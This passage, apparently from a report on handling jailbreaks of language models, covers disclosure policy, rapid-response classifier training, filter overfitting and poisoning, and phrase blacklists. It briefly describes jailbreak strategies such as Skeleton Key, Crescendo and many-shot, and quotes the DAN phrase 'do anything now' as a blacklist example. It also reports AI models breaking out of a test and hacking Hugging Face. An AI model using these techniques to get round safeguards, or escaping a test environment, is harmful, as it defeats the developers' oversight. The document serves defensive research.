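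| Who gets the prompt | Who gains most | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Small developers and academics, who can test it at once, but also attackers who couldn't have found it themselves | Developers who haven't fixed their models yet, and anyone the attackers harm |
| Only the affected developers, while the public gets a description | Policymakers and users, who learn that the weakness exists | Small developers, who have to reconstruct the prompt |
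| Vetted researchers as well | Academics who pass the vetting, and readers who rely on their checks | Skilled amateurs without an institution |
| A closed group of developers | The members | Small developers and academics |
| One vendor | That vendor | Other vendors with the same flaw, and their users |

A small company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model may have no security testers. If someone publishes a jailbreak in full, the company can try it on its chatbot the same day. If the prompt circulates only among members of the Frontier Model Forum, the company may not learn of it until a customer uses it. Academics without access to the prompt can't check a developer's claim that its new filter stops the attack.

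Ordinary software security is already moving towards closed groups. In *AI Openness*, Saini describes companies that privately pool flaws found by AI, develop fixes under embargo, and deliver the repaired software to paying subscribers or vetted members before telling the public. One such scheme, Chainguard's Athena, launched on 15 June 2026 with members including Cisco and the bank BNY. Saini worries that the security of open-source software will come to depend on subscriptions and memberships. People outside a jailbreak exchange could be even worse off, because they would get nothing unless the members eventually published.

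Vetted access would help academics, but somebody has to decide who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports and rules of engagement for outside researchers in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Judging applicants by their conduct is probably fairer than judging them by their credentials, since some good testers have no university post or prefer to stay anonymous.

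Reporting a jailbreak to a single vendor is the right choice only when it works on that vendor's models alone. If it also works on other companies' models, a bounty's confidentiality terms can leave those companies exposed by preventing the finder from warning them.

### The case for publishing prompts

Attackers already trade jailbreaks, so keeping a prompt secret may mostly keep it from defenders. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the building blocks of FAR.AI's working jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Collecting such material in one place helps a small developer a lot and saves a determined attacker only those fifteen minutes. This argument only covers prompts already in circulation, though, and a new combination of public parts may work even if each part fails alone.

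Publication also lets other people check a finding. In the Fable 5 dispute, apparently only one outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, had read the disputed report. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI describes a similar confusion about jailbreaks in general. Posts on Twitter make models look very easy to break, some company papers make them look hard to break, and academic results don't settle the matter.

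Claims about defences need checking too. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers spent much of the past decade on improvised defences that seemed effective until later evaluations showed that most were flawed. A filter that only its developer can test therefore deserves less trust. But a few competent people with access to the prompt can check a defence, so the prompt doesn't need to be given to everyone.

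The third argument is that publicity makes vendors act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead of signing a confidentiality agreement, and that some researchers publish flaws to force a quick fix. But pressure doesn't always require publishing the prompt. The US government got Fable 5 taken offline while Amazon's report stayed private, because the government believed Amazon. An unknown researcher whose emails go unanswered can't count on being believed, and may see posting the prompt as the only way to prove that the jailbreak works. An independent body that could publicly confirm a jailbreak without printing it would remove much of this reason to publish.

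### The case for holding prompts back

Criminals and terrorists use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. A group that needs to train its members in jailbreaking would benefit from a ready-made prompt.

Experience with software suggests that attackers can act before a repair reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes alone and produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A detailed description of a jailbreak could give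 away a working prompt in the same way, because an attacker can ask a model to write prompts that fit the description.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Firefox users have to install an update, but the developer of a hosted chatbot can protect every user by changing a filter once, without publishing the change.

Some software maintainers have questioned whether embargoes still make sense when AI tools let many people find the same flaw at about the same time. Greg (2026), replying on a security mailing list, objected that dropping an embargo interrupts the people making the fixes without getting those fixes in place, and that such interruptions are so disruptive that they should be kept for real emergencies. By the same logic, publishing a jailbreak early makes most sense when attackers are already using it and companies are ignoring it.

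Publishing a prompt after a fix isn't entirely safe either. In an article from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, the researcher Apostol Vassilev argues that nobody can patch a language model once and expect it to stay secure. Defenders have to keep looking for weaknesses until finding new exploits takes more resources than attackers have. A published prompt makes this harder because it gives attackers an easy starting point for variants.

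Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a jailbreak prompt that works on one today will still work on the same file in ten years. The prompt would mainly help people who can't remove the refusal training themselves, or who use the model through a service that someone else runs.

### How much harm a leak would do

The harm depends on whether the prompt is new, how many systems it works on, how soon their developers can update them, and what it unlocks. A rough formula puts these together. Let *k* be the share of likely attackers who already have the jailbreak or something equally good. Let *h* be the harm that all the likely attackers together would do per day with one vulnerable system, and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the number of days that each of *n* systems stays vulnerable after the leak. Then

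added harm = (1 − *k*) · *h* · (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

Suppose a jailbreak works on three hosted models, whose developers take 2, 5 and 30 days to block it. The models are vulnerable for a combined 37 days, 30 of which are due to the slowest developer. If the finder had warned only the fastest developer in advance, the total would still be 35 days.

For some harms, adding up the days that each model stays vulnerable is misleading. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs a good answer from only one model, so the risk lasts until the last capable model is fixed. The slowest developer therefore matters even more, and if any capable model has open weights, the risk lasts indefinitely.

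The two extremes look like this:

| | Well-known role-play prompt, such as DAN | New universal jailbreak in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | On forums since the first months of ChatGPT | Perhaps known to one person |
| Systems affected | Mostly old or weakly defended models | Possibly several leading models |
| Time to repair | Many developers have long blocked it | Days to months for hosted models, never for downloaded copies |
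| What it unlocks | Mainly answers from models with limited abilities | Possibly expert help with a pathogen |

Publishing the DAN prompt again does almost no harm, because *k* is close to 1. It might help a student or a small developer learn how jailbreaks work.

For the new biology jailbreak, *k* is close to 0. Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's January 2026 defences, so very few attackers could find one for themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave relay Anthropic's worry that someone who did find one might sell it on a black market if no company offers a well-paid, legitimate way to report it. The prompt should go to every affected developer and to government testers. The public should get at most a general description, and only after the fix.

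Old jailbreaks can still work on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN tested jailbreaks it already knew on Claude Fable 5 and found that 11 worked on the day of release. It also gives figures of 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the value of its collection, but the suspension cut the testing short, so the true number for Fable 5 may be higher. Anyone planning to publish an old prompt should first test it on the newest models.

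### How recent papers handle release

Some academic researchers share their jailbreak prompts openly, while others keep nearly all of them secret. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, requires entrants to release their attack prompts so that others can reproduce the results. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can then train their models on those prompts, so the models score better without becoming more robust.

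For the MLCommons benchmark, which keeps its prompts private, they treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic outcome, not the typical one. For each type of harm they considered:

- how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be
- whether the content has any lawful purpose
- whether attackers mainly lack information or mainly lack materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

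They applied this test to results as well as prompts. For weapons of mass destruction, MLCommons publishes only an average across all eight models, because a score for each model could show attackers which ones to target. FAR.AI instead ranks leading models by name according to how cheaply an attacker can get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The ranking puts pressure on the weakest developers but also helps attackers choose a model. Publishing it is easier to defend for hosted models, whose developers can respond, than for open-weight ones.

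Child-safety experts told MLCommons that individual models' scores on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to abuse. MLCommons expects to publish these scores once it can give reliable margins of error.

MLCommons also reserves the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. This vetted access answers much of the argument that independent checks are possible only if prompts are public, but it depends on MLCommons choosing reviewers who are willing to disagree with it.

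An independent researcher can set up something similar. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, divides the material into two tiers. The public tier contains the test protocol, scoring rules and sanitised prompts. Where a model had produced something close to working attack code, Schwarz replaced details such as file paths and system calls with placeholders but kept the order of steps. The restricted tier contains the full transcripts, which only peer reviewers and affected companies can see. Schwarz also notified those companies so they could reproduce the problems and work on fixes.

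Readers of the public tier might wonder whether the restricted archive is genuine, or whether someone changed it later. Schwarz offers reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment, which deals with the second worry. In a common version, the researcher combines the archive *m* with a random number *r* and calculates a short fingerprint with a hash function *H*:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

The researcher gives out *c* first. An auditor who later receives *m* and *r* repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches *c*. Changing even one letter of the archive would produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the prompts, so a researcher could also post it publicly to prove who found a jailbreak first. Someone still has to test whether the jailbreak works, because the fingerprint can't show that.

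Withholding attack prompts achieves little if other released files contain them or make it easy to generate new ones. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds its attack prompts but releases the code and conversation logs, and lists a model trained to write attacks among the released tools. Anyone with that model could generate replacements for the withheld prompts. Ordinary models are less reliable for writing attacks, and GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in early trials. The system's logs also record the attacker's prompt in every round, so the published logs would have to omit that field to keep the prompts private.

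Companies that collect jailbreaks sometimes delay publication for a long time. In April 2026, 0DIN (2026) published a jailbreak that it had disclosed nearly nine months earlier, on 15 July 2025. The jailbreak affected 18 models from seven companies, although 0DIN rated its severity as low. A delay that long gives slower companies time to respond, but it makes no difference for the affected open-weight models.

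### Are new jailbreak papers worth publishing?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on the machine learning site ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers add little. Researchers compete for slightly higher attack success rates, as they once competed for slightly better scores on ImageNet, an image recognition test. Role play and encodings are already known to break models, so another fictional scenario or cipher teaches nothing new. Showing that a small change makes a patched attack work again also teaches nothing new, because patches don't remove the underlying weakness. Rando would rather see papers that break a defence its makers call robust, or that examine new kinds of systems.

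Rando also reports three replies from colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. Rando agrees, but thinks that posts like this one still encourage people to reflect. Another is that even small advances draw people into the field and build up knowledge. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems.

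The last reply is that models are becoming more robust. Rando agrees that they are in practice, but credits most of the progress to complex closed systems and notes that every system has still been broken in some way. Growing secrecy also makes it harder for scientists to tell what has improved. Later evidence supports both sides. The best models now take far more effort to break, but outsiders still know little about why.

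If Rando is right, publishing the full prompt for a minor variant has almost no scientific value to weigh against the risk. But the prompt may still help a developer, who needs many examples of the same trick to build a good filter. Researchers could send such prompts to a shared collection and write papers only about new ideas.

### Theft from a shared collection

A single break-in at a shared collection could expose every working jailbreak in it. Even large, well-known repositories are vulnerable. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026). A jailbreak collection would therefore have to withstand capable AI agents as well as human thieves.

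Exact model versions and success rates make a list of jailbreak prompts useful to defenders, but they would also show anyone who stole the list which prompt to try on which product.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the collection in a given year (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be 11% with six companies and 64% with fifty. Admitting small developers and academics to the exchange would be fairer, but it would make a leak much more likely if everyone received the whole collection.

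Tiered access can reduce this risk. Prompts that are old or already patched could go to a wide group, while the few that still extract weapons knowledge could go only to developers whose models they affect. The organisation that holds the collection could also test the most dangerous prompts on a member's model and share only the results. The member would learn whether its model is vulnerable without holding the prompts, though it would eventually need examples to train a filter. Nobody needs to share the models' harmful answers, which may be more dangerous than the prompts and are less useful for building an input filter.

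### Personal data in shared logs

Prompts taken from user logs may contain private information, which is rare in prompts written by paid testers. People paste emails, medical details and work documents into chatbots. Harmful requests can also name a victim, for instance when someone wants help stalking a particular person or writing them a fraudulent message. Sharing such a log could expose the victim a second time.

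Many jailbreaks are reusable templates, which usually have two parts, the text that gets round the safeguards and the request itself. The developer can replace the request with a neutral test question, check that the jailbreak still works, and share only that version. This is much harder for a long conversation in which the user gradually persuades the model to comply, because the personal details may be part of what makes the jailbreak work. Automatic tools can remove names and addresses, but a description of someone's job, town and illness may still identify them.

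The Frontier Model Forum's brief on information sharing has no rule for personal data. The Forum's members may use what they receive to profile "threat actors" (the people behind attacks), and such a profile is personal data almost by definition. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to pass such data on, even for security.

Some of the people in those profiles will be innocent, because a novelist or a security student can trigger the same filter as a criminal. If companies act on each other's profiles without checking them, one company's mistake could lock an innocent person out of several products. Developers could limit the damage by sharing the technique freely, but sharing account details only after a human has reviewed the case and with a set date for deleting them.

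## Training filters on shared jailbreak examples

A developer that receives a jailbreak from a partner or through a bug bounty can train a classifier on it. A few examples are usually not enough to train on, so developers have a language model write more.

### How rapid response works

Updating a filter soon after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak is called rapid response. Suppose someone discovers a new role-play prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions for explosives. The developer then goes through these steps:

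1. It notices the attack, through a bounty report, a shared collection or a search of past conversations.
2. It has a language model write many variants, a step called proliferation. The model first summarises how the jailbreak works, then applies the same trick to other harmful requests.
3. It adds harmless prompts from ordinary users, so that the filter doesn't learn to block everything.
4. It updates the filter, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing classifier a little further on the new examples.
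5. It sets the threshold above which the filter blocks a prompt.
6. It tests the filter on attacks and harmless prompts that it left out of the training data, including altered versions of the attack.
7. It deploys the new filter and watches for the next jailbreak.

The threshold in step 5 decides how cautious the filter is. A classifier gives each prompt *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the filter blocks the prompt if the score is at least *t*. The developer chooses the largest share α of harmless prompts that it is willing to block, then takes the lowest *t* for which

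share of harmless prompts with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* is at most α

With 10,000 harmless prompts and α at 0.1%, the filter is allowed to block up to ten of them. A developer can catch more jailbreaks just by lowering *t*, so an updated filter is better only if it catches more of them at the same α.

### The 2024 experiment

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed this approach because attackers kept breaking supposedly robust defences, some within hours of release. (The lead author, Alwin Peng, is not the Peng who led the review that sorts jailbreaks into six families.)

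The researchers defended three chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In front of each they put Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta that checks prompts. They then attacked with six published strategies, each in a familiar version that the defender had seen an example of and an altered version that it hadn't:

| Strategy | What the attacker does | What changes in the altered version |
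|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Has a second language model rewrite the request until it works | Misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task, such as completing code | A different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | A further instruction about the answer |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | More examples |
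| Crescendo | Escalates gradually over several messages | Encoded messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | A different code |

Each strategy was paired with 100 harmful requests for training, another 100 for the familiar test and a third 100 for the altered one. Even the familiar attacks therefore asked for things that had not come up in training. In the main test, the defender saw one successful attack per strategy, from which Llama 3.1 70B tried to write 1,000 variants. The researchers compared five ways of using them:

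- **Regexes.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a regular expression for each jailbreak and variant. It had up to five tries to match the jailbreak without matching any of a set of harmless prompts.
- **Fine-tuned classifier.** The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 further on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and as many harmless prompts.
- **Embeddings.** A small program turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model separated the harmful from the harmless.
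- **Similar examples.** Llama Guard 2 stayed as it was, but received the five most similar known jailbreaks along with each new prompt.
- **Reminders.** Claude wrote short reminders of the chatbot's principles, which the system added to users' prompts.

The fine-tuned classifier did best. Averaged over the chatbots, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on altered ones. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that succeeded before, about 4 familiar and 64 altered ones would still succeed.

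The regexes also did well against familiar attacks, cutting the attacks' success more than 15-fold from one example per strategy. But they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the classifier did. Peng and colleagues plot the regexes' results on altered attacks but don't state the exact figure. The classifier worked roughly as well on altered attacks as the regexes did on familiar ones.

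This is probably because a regex matches characters. If an attacker switches to a different code, nearly every character changes but the trick stays the same. A classifier built on a language model has at least a chance of learning the trick. The embeddings, which also rely on a simple measure of similarity, were much less effective against altered attacks too.

Much of the classifier's success came from the variants. Across the familiar and altered tests, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded without them, compared with about 1.3% when all of them were used. For the regexes and embeddings, the variants only halved the rate. The researchers repeated the original examples until the training set without variants was just as large, so the improvement must have come from variety. More capable models also wrote better variants for the classifier. Its attack success rate was about 40% lower with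 variants from the strongest model than with those from the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily as the models improved. The choice of model made little difference to the other defences.

Some variants were faulty. When asked to adapt a jailbreak to a request for a bomb, the model instead wrote a prompt asking for a device to warn a community of emergencies. If a developer leaves such a prompt in the training data labelled as an attack, the classifier may learn to block harmless questions.

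All five defences made the chatbots refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Peng and colleagues again plot the refusal rates without giving exact figures, but they consider the increases acceptable. The classifier's increase was among the smallest. It would probably do worse on harmless prompts from other sources, because its harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that this may have helped.

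They also name several limits of rapid response. It works only if the developer notices a jailbreak and deploys the fix before attackers do much with it. It offers little protection where a single answer could cause great harm. Attackers who know how the system learns may also design jailbreaks to exploit it. A further limit is that the altered attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing a prompt until it worked.

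### How Anthropic uses rapid response

Anthropic adopted the method within months. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, lists proliferation as one of the company's responses to new jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test than the original experiment. The company took about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack an earlier system and split them into an older and a newer half. Training on variants of the older prompts cut the success rate of the newer prompts from 11% to 0.53%.

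Splitting by date makes sense because a developer can only train on attacks that have already happened. But both halves came from the same testing campaign, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones, and many may have come from the same people. Cunningham and colleagues later tested Anthropic's next generation of classifiers more strictly, using about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. Their best linear probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks.

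Training is the fastest part of updating a filter. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deployment could take days. It expected to fix many jailbreaks in 1 to 10 days. In the simple race model above, which uses invented numbers, cutting the delay from a month to ten days raises the chance that five pooling developers beat five pooling attackers from 30% to 42%. Fast training helps little if a developer takes weeks to hear about a jailbreak, which is a good argument for sharing early.

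In 2025, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak for its biological safeguards would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The forecast excluded jailbreaks that attackers keep private.

The updates also make classifiers block more harmless requests from ordinary users. In the 16,000-prompt test, the updated classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could reverse this increase by training on additional harmless biology data. The classifier that Anthropic retrained for Fable 5 in 2026 also blocked more harmless coding requests.

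Some jailbreaks need a new design instead of more examples, and Anthropic allowed weeks to months for these. One such redesign was the exchange classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues made from their ordinary input classifier with no special training. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half as many per attempt. A weakness counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Because testers found so few weaknesses and the two filters were used with different chatbots, the true improvement could be much larger or smaller.

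### Why filters fail on new jailbreaks

A filter overfits when it learns features of its training examples that don't carry over to other jailbreaks. For instance, Piet and colleagues noticed that many universal jailbreaks from 2023 had the phrase "if you have understood" near the end. They searched a collection of supposed jailbreaks for a few such phrases and got 318 matches, of which 223 were real universal jailbreaks. A classifier trained on that collection could score well just by learning the phrases, then miss the next year's jailbreaks if people had stopped using those phrases.

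Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The table gives the share of correct decisions for five of them:

| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
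| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The filter that scored best on public prompts scored 57 points lower on new ones. The drop isn't necessarily due to overfitting, because the two sets aren't directly comparable. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a filter that lets almost everything through would get many public prompts right and nearly all the new ones wrong.

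Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts allow a rough correction for this. Qwen3Guard still does far worse on new prompts: it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, but only 29–36% of the harmful new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B was lenient on both sets, catching about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so most of its apparent drop disappears.

Even the corrected drop for Qwen3Guard has more than one possible explanation. Its training data may have included the public prompts, as Young suspects but can't prove. The new prompts also differ in style, since most give the request a plausible context, while many public ones are openly harmful. Some of the new prompts are mild enough that a good filter might allow them. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database.

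On average, the ten filters still let through 46% of a set of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. The developers of the weaker filters could therefore benefit from training them on old collections that no longer help the best-defended developers.

Pooling more datasets doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, plain harmful requests and harmless text, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models. Fomin tested the classifiers on new prompts from the datasets used in training, which is the usual test, and also, more strictly, on a dataset left out of training.

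AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one, which means the classifier ranked 88 pairs in 1,000 wrongly, up from 4. Accuracy dropped by about 1 point on one dataset and 25 on another. For classifiers based on three other models, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

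Many datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that identifies a prompt's source can label the prompt correctly without detecting an attack. A separate classifier identified prompts' source datasets with 96.6% accuracy. However, the gap remained in datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, and removing the clearest shortcuts barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it.

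Newer detectors haven't solved the problem. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared two kinds of detector, each trained on one public dataset and tested on another. The newer kind had a lower average false positive rate (33% versus 47%) but missed more of the harmful prompts (26% versus 17%). Either error rate would be far too high for a commercial chatbot.

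### Variety and freshness in a shared repository

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a filter trained on several developers' jailbreaks works better than one trained on a single developer's. Fomin's experiment comes closest, and it suggests that training on many datasets from different sources does not guarantee good results on a new source.

Shared jailbreaks are still likely to help somewhat, because a classifier that reads prompts can learn from a jailbreak that doesn't work on the developer's own model, and may then recognise an improved version that does. A company with strong safeguards might therefore gain more from training on its partners' jailbreaks than the low transfer rates imply.

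The size of the collection seems to matter less than its variety. Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available examples. In the 2024 experiment, varied examples worked better than the same number of repeated ones. Since every member can generate its own variants, a hundred jailbreaks that each use a different idea may well be more useful than ten thousand from one testing campaign. Long lists are still useful if the entries really differ.

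A filter gets worse over time if it isn't updated. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, it missed 0.3% of the jailbreaks from 2023, compared with 4% without retraining, and it blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts in both cases. People didn't have to label the new prompts, because training the detector on its own labels worked equally well.

Self-training only worked when the detector started with enough labelled data. When people labelled just the first week of data instead of the first month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for one that kept getting human labels. Both detectors blocked 0.3% of harmless prompts in this comparison. A small developer without many labelled examples could get its initial set from a shared repository.

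The changes during 2023 were also fairly small. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset came from 76 templates combined with different harmful requests. The researchers then tested the retrained detector on two automated attacks that were missing from the data. It caught only 10% of the prompts that got harmful answers for one attack and 14% for the other. Thousands more role-play prompts would probably not have helped much, but the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that a few examples of the missing attacks might have.

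Anthropic, however, reports that training against one category of jailbreak can also protect against entirely new ones. That may be true of its own classifiers, which it trains on a wide range of synthetic attacks, but a developer can't count on the same protection from a filter trained on a narrow collection.

Piet and colleagues also built a slower check that needs no training examples. It separates a suspected jailbreak from its harmful request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and tests whether a small model answers them. The check caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated attacks. A repository could use a similar check to find new kinds of jailbreak in members' logs and confirm that submissions work.

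Contributors could make overfitting less likely by sending harmless prompts in the same format and style as their jailbreaks, so that a classifier can't rely on the style alone. The repository should also keep some jailbreaks out of the training data for testing, ideally ones from people who contributed nothing else, and replace them as they become known.

Each member would have to run such tests on its own filter. In Fomin's stricter test, two classifiers were trained on the same prompts, but on one dataset the classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the one based on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

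Members would also have to vet what they receive. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that tampering with 1% of the training data could make a retrained classifier block up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless prompt, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. A shared repository could spread such tampering to every member at once. Testing the updated filter on a broad set of harmless prompts would reveal the wrongful blocking if the set included the targeted type. The missed jailbreaks are harder to detect, because the filter can look normal until an attacker uses the weakness.

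## How phrase blacklists work and what they miss

A developer can add a phrase to a blacklist in minutes, while retraining and deploying a classifier may take days. But the new entry stops only texts that contain the phrase, and attackers have many ways to avoid it.

### From a phrase to a blocked prompt

Suppose a developer wants to block copies of the DAN prompt. It goes through four steps:

1. It chooses an entry. "Do anything now" is a good one because it is typical of the prompt and fairly rare elsewhere, whereas "anything" would block far too much.
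2. It normalises each incoming text, which means converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. For example, it can change capitals to small letters, reduce repeated spaces to one, and replace lookalike characters, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a".
3. It searches the normalised text for the entry.
4. If it finds a match, it blocks the text, flags it for review, or passes it to a stronger check such as a classifier.

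Normalisation matters because a computer compares character codes, not shapes or sounds. "Now" and "now" are therefore different strings, and so are two words that look identical on screen but use letters from different alphabets. Google offers an option to ignore accents, so an entry for "cafe" also matches "café". A chatbot company's help page, *Denied words*, describes a filter that ignores case and punctuation.

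Too much normalisation creates false matches. If a developer removes all spaces to catch words typed with a space between each letter, "The storm hit many towns" will match an entry for "hitman".

The developer also has to decide whether an entry may match part of a word. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* gives the example of a ban on "Hello", which also blocks "Helloworld" under substring matching but not under whole-word matching. Matching whole words avoids many accidental blocks, but the developer has to list plurals and other forms separately. Whole-word matching is also harder in Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

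In a regex such as `do\s+(anything|everything)\s+now`, `\s+` stands for one or more spaces or line breaks, and the brackets allow either word. Regexes are harder to read than plain phrases and easier to get wrong. If a pattern is badly written, some search programs try so many ways of matching it that searching one long text can take minutes.

### Searching for every entry at once

The simplest way to search is to try each entry at each position in the text. With 10,000 entries and a prompt of 2,000 characters, that takes about 20 million comparisons. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975, reads the text only once, however many entries there are.

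The algorithm first arranges the entries in a tree, where entries that begin with the same letters share a branch. Each point in the tree represents the beginning of at least one entry. The algorithm then adds links between branches, which it follows to continue searching when a partial match fails.

Suppose the list has two entries, "do anything now" and "anything goes", and the text is "do anything goes". The algorithm follows the first entry's branch through "do anything " and then finds a "g" where the entry has an "n". The link at that point leads to the second entry's branch, just after "anything ", because the text so far ends with those characters. The algorithm continues from there and finds "anything goes" without rereading any of the text.

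If the entries have *m* characters in total, the text has *n* characters and there are *z* matches, the running time is proportional to

*m* + *n* + *z*

The *m* part applies only when the developer builds the tree or changes the list. The *n* part stays small because each character of text moves the search at most one step further along a branch, and each link moves it at least one step back towards the root. The search can't go back more steps than it has gone forward, so a 2,000-character prompt needs at most about 4,000 moves. An ordinary processor can do that in well under a millisecond.

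The algorithm finds only exact strings, so a developer would normally use it for plain phrases and run a smaller set of regexes separately.

### Prompts, answers and single tokens

A list can check what the user sends or what the model writes, or it can restrict the model while it is writing.

| Where the list acts | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Copies of a known jailbreak, before the model does any work | The user can reword the prompt |
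| The answer | Listed words and strings, however the user asked for them | The user may already have read part of the answer |
| Single output tokens | A word that the developer never wants the model to write | The model can express the same thing in other words |

A Microsoft service illustrates the difference between the first two. If a prompt matches the list, the user gets an error message instead of an answer. If the answer matches, the service cuts it off there, so the user may keep the text before the match.

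A developer can avoid showing the start of a forbidden phrase by delaying the text slightly. The filter needs to hold back only the latest characters that could still begin a blacklisted phrase, and the current position in the Aho–Corasick tree shows how many there are.

Lists of single tokens work differently. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Some programming interfaces let a developer set the probability of chosen tokens to zero. If the banned token *b* had probability *p*_*b*, the probability of every other token *i* rises from *p*_*i* to

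*p*_*i* / (1 − *p*_*b*)

If the banned word had a 40% chance of coming next and a synonym had 30%, the ban raises the synonym's chance to 50%. The model continues with another word instead of refusing. If the token for "explosive" were banned, the model would therefore write the same instructions with a different noun. The ban might also damage harmless text, because many words share the same tokens. Token bans are reasonable for keeping a competitor's name out of an advertisement, but they do little against a jailbreak.

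### Word filters from the large cloud providers

Companies that build products on someone else's model can usually switch on a ready-made list function. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the one in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. Its limits are similar to Microsoft's in number but not in flexibility:

| | Microsoft | Amazon Bedrock |
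|---|---|---|
| Largest list | 10,000 terms | 10,000 items |
| Longest entry | 1,000 characters | Three words |
| Matching | Exact or regex | Exact |
| Applies to | Prompts, answers or both | Prompts, answers or both |
| Ready-made list | English profanity | Profanity, continually updated |

A Bedrock customer can set the filter to block a match or only report it. Reporting is a sensible way to test a new entry, because the customer can count how many ordinary conversations the entry would have blocked.

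The three-word limit allows "do anything now" but is too short for most sentences that would identify a jailbreak prompt. AWS suggests using the filter for profanity, offensive words, and the names of competitors or products. Microsoft considers its classifier-based filters sufficient for most purposes and offers lists for terms specific to one customer, which might include slang for self-harm in a local language that the classifier doesn't recognise.

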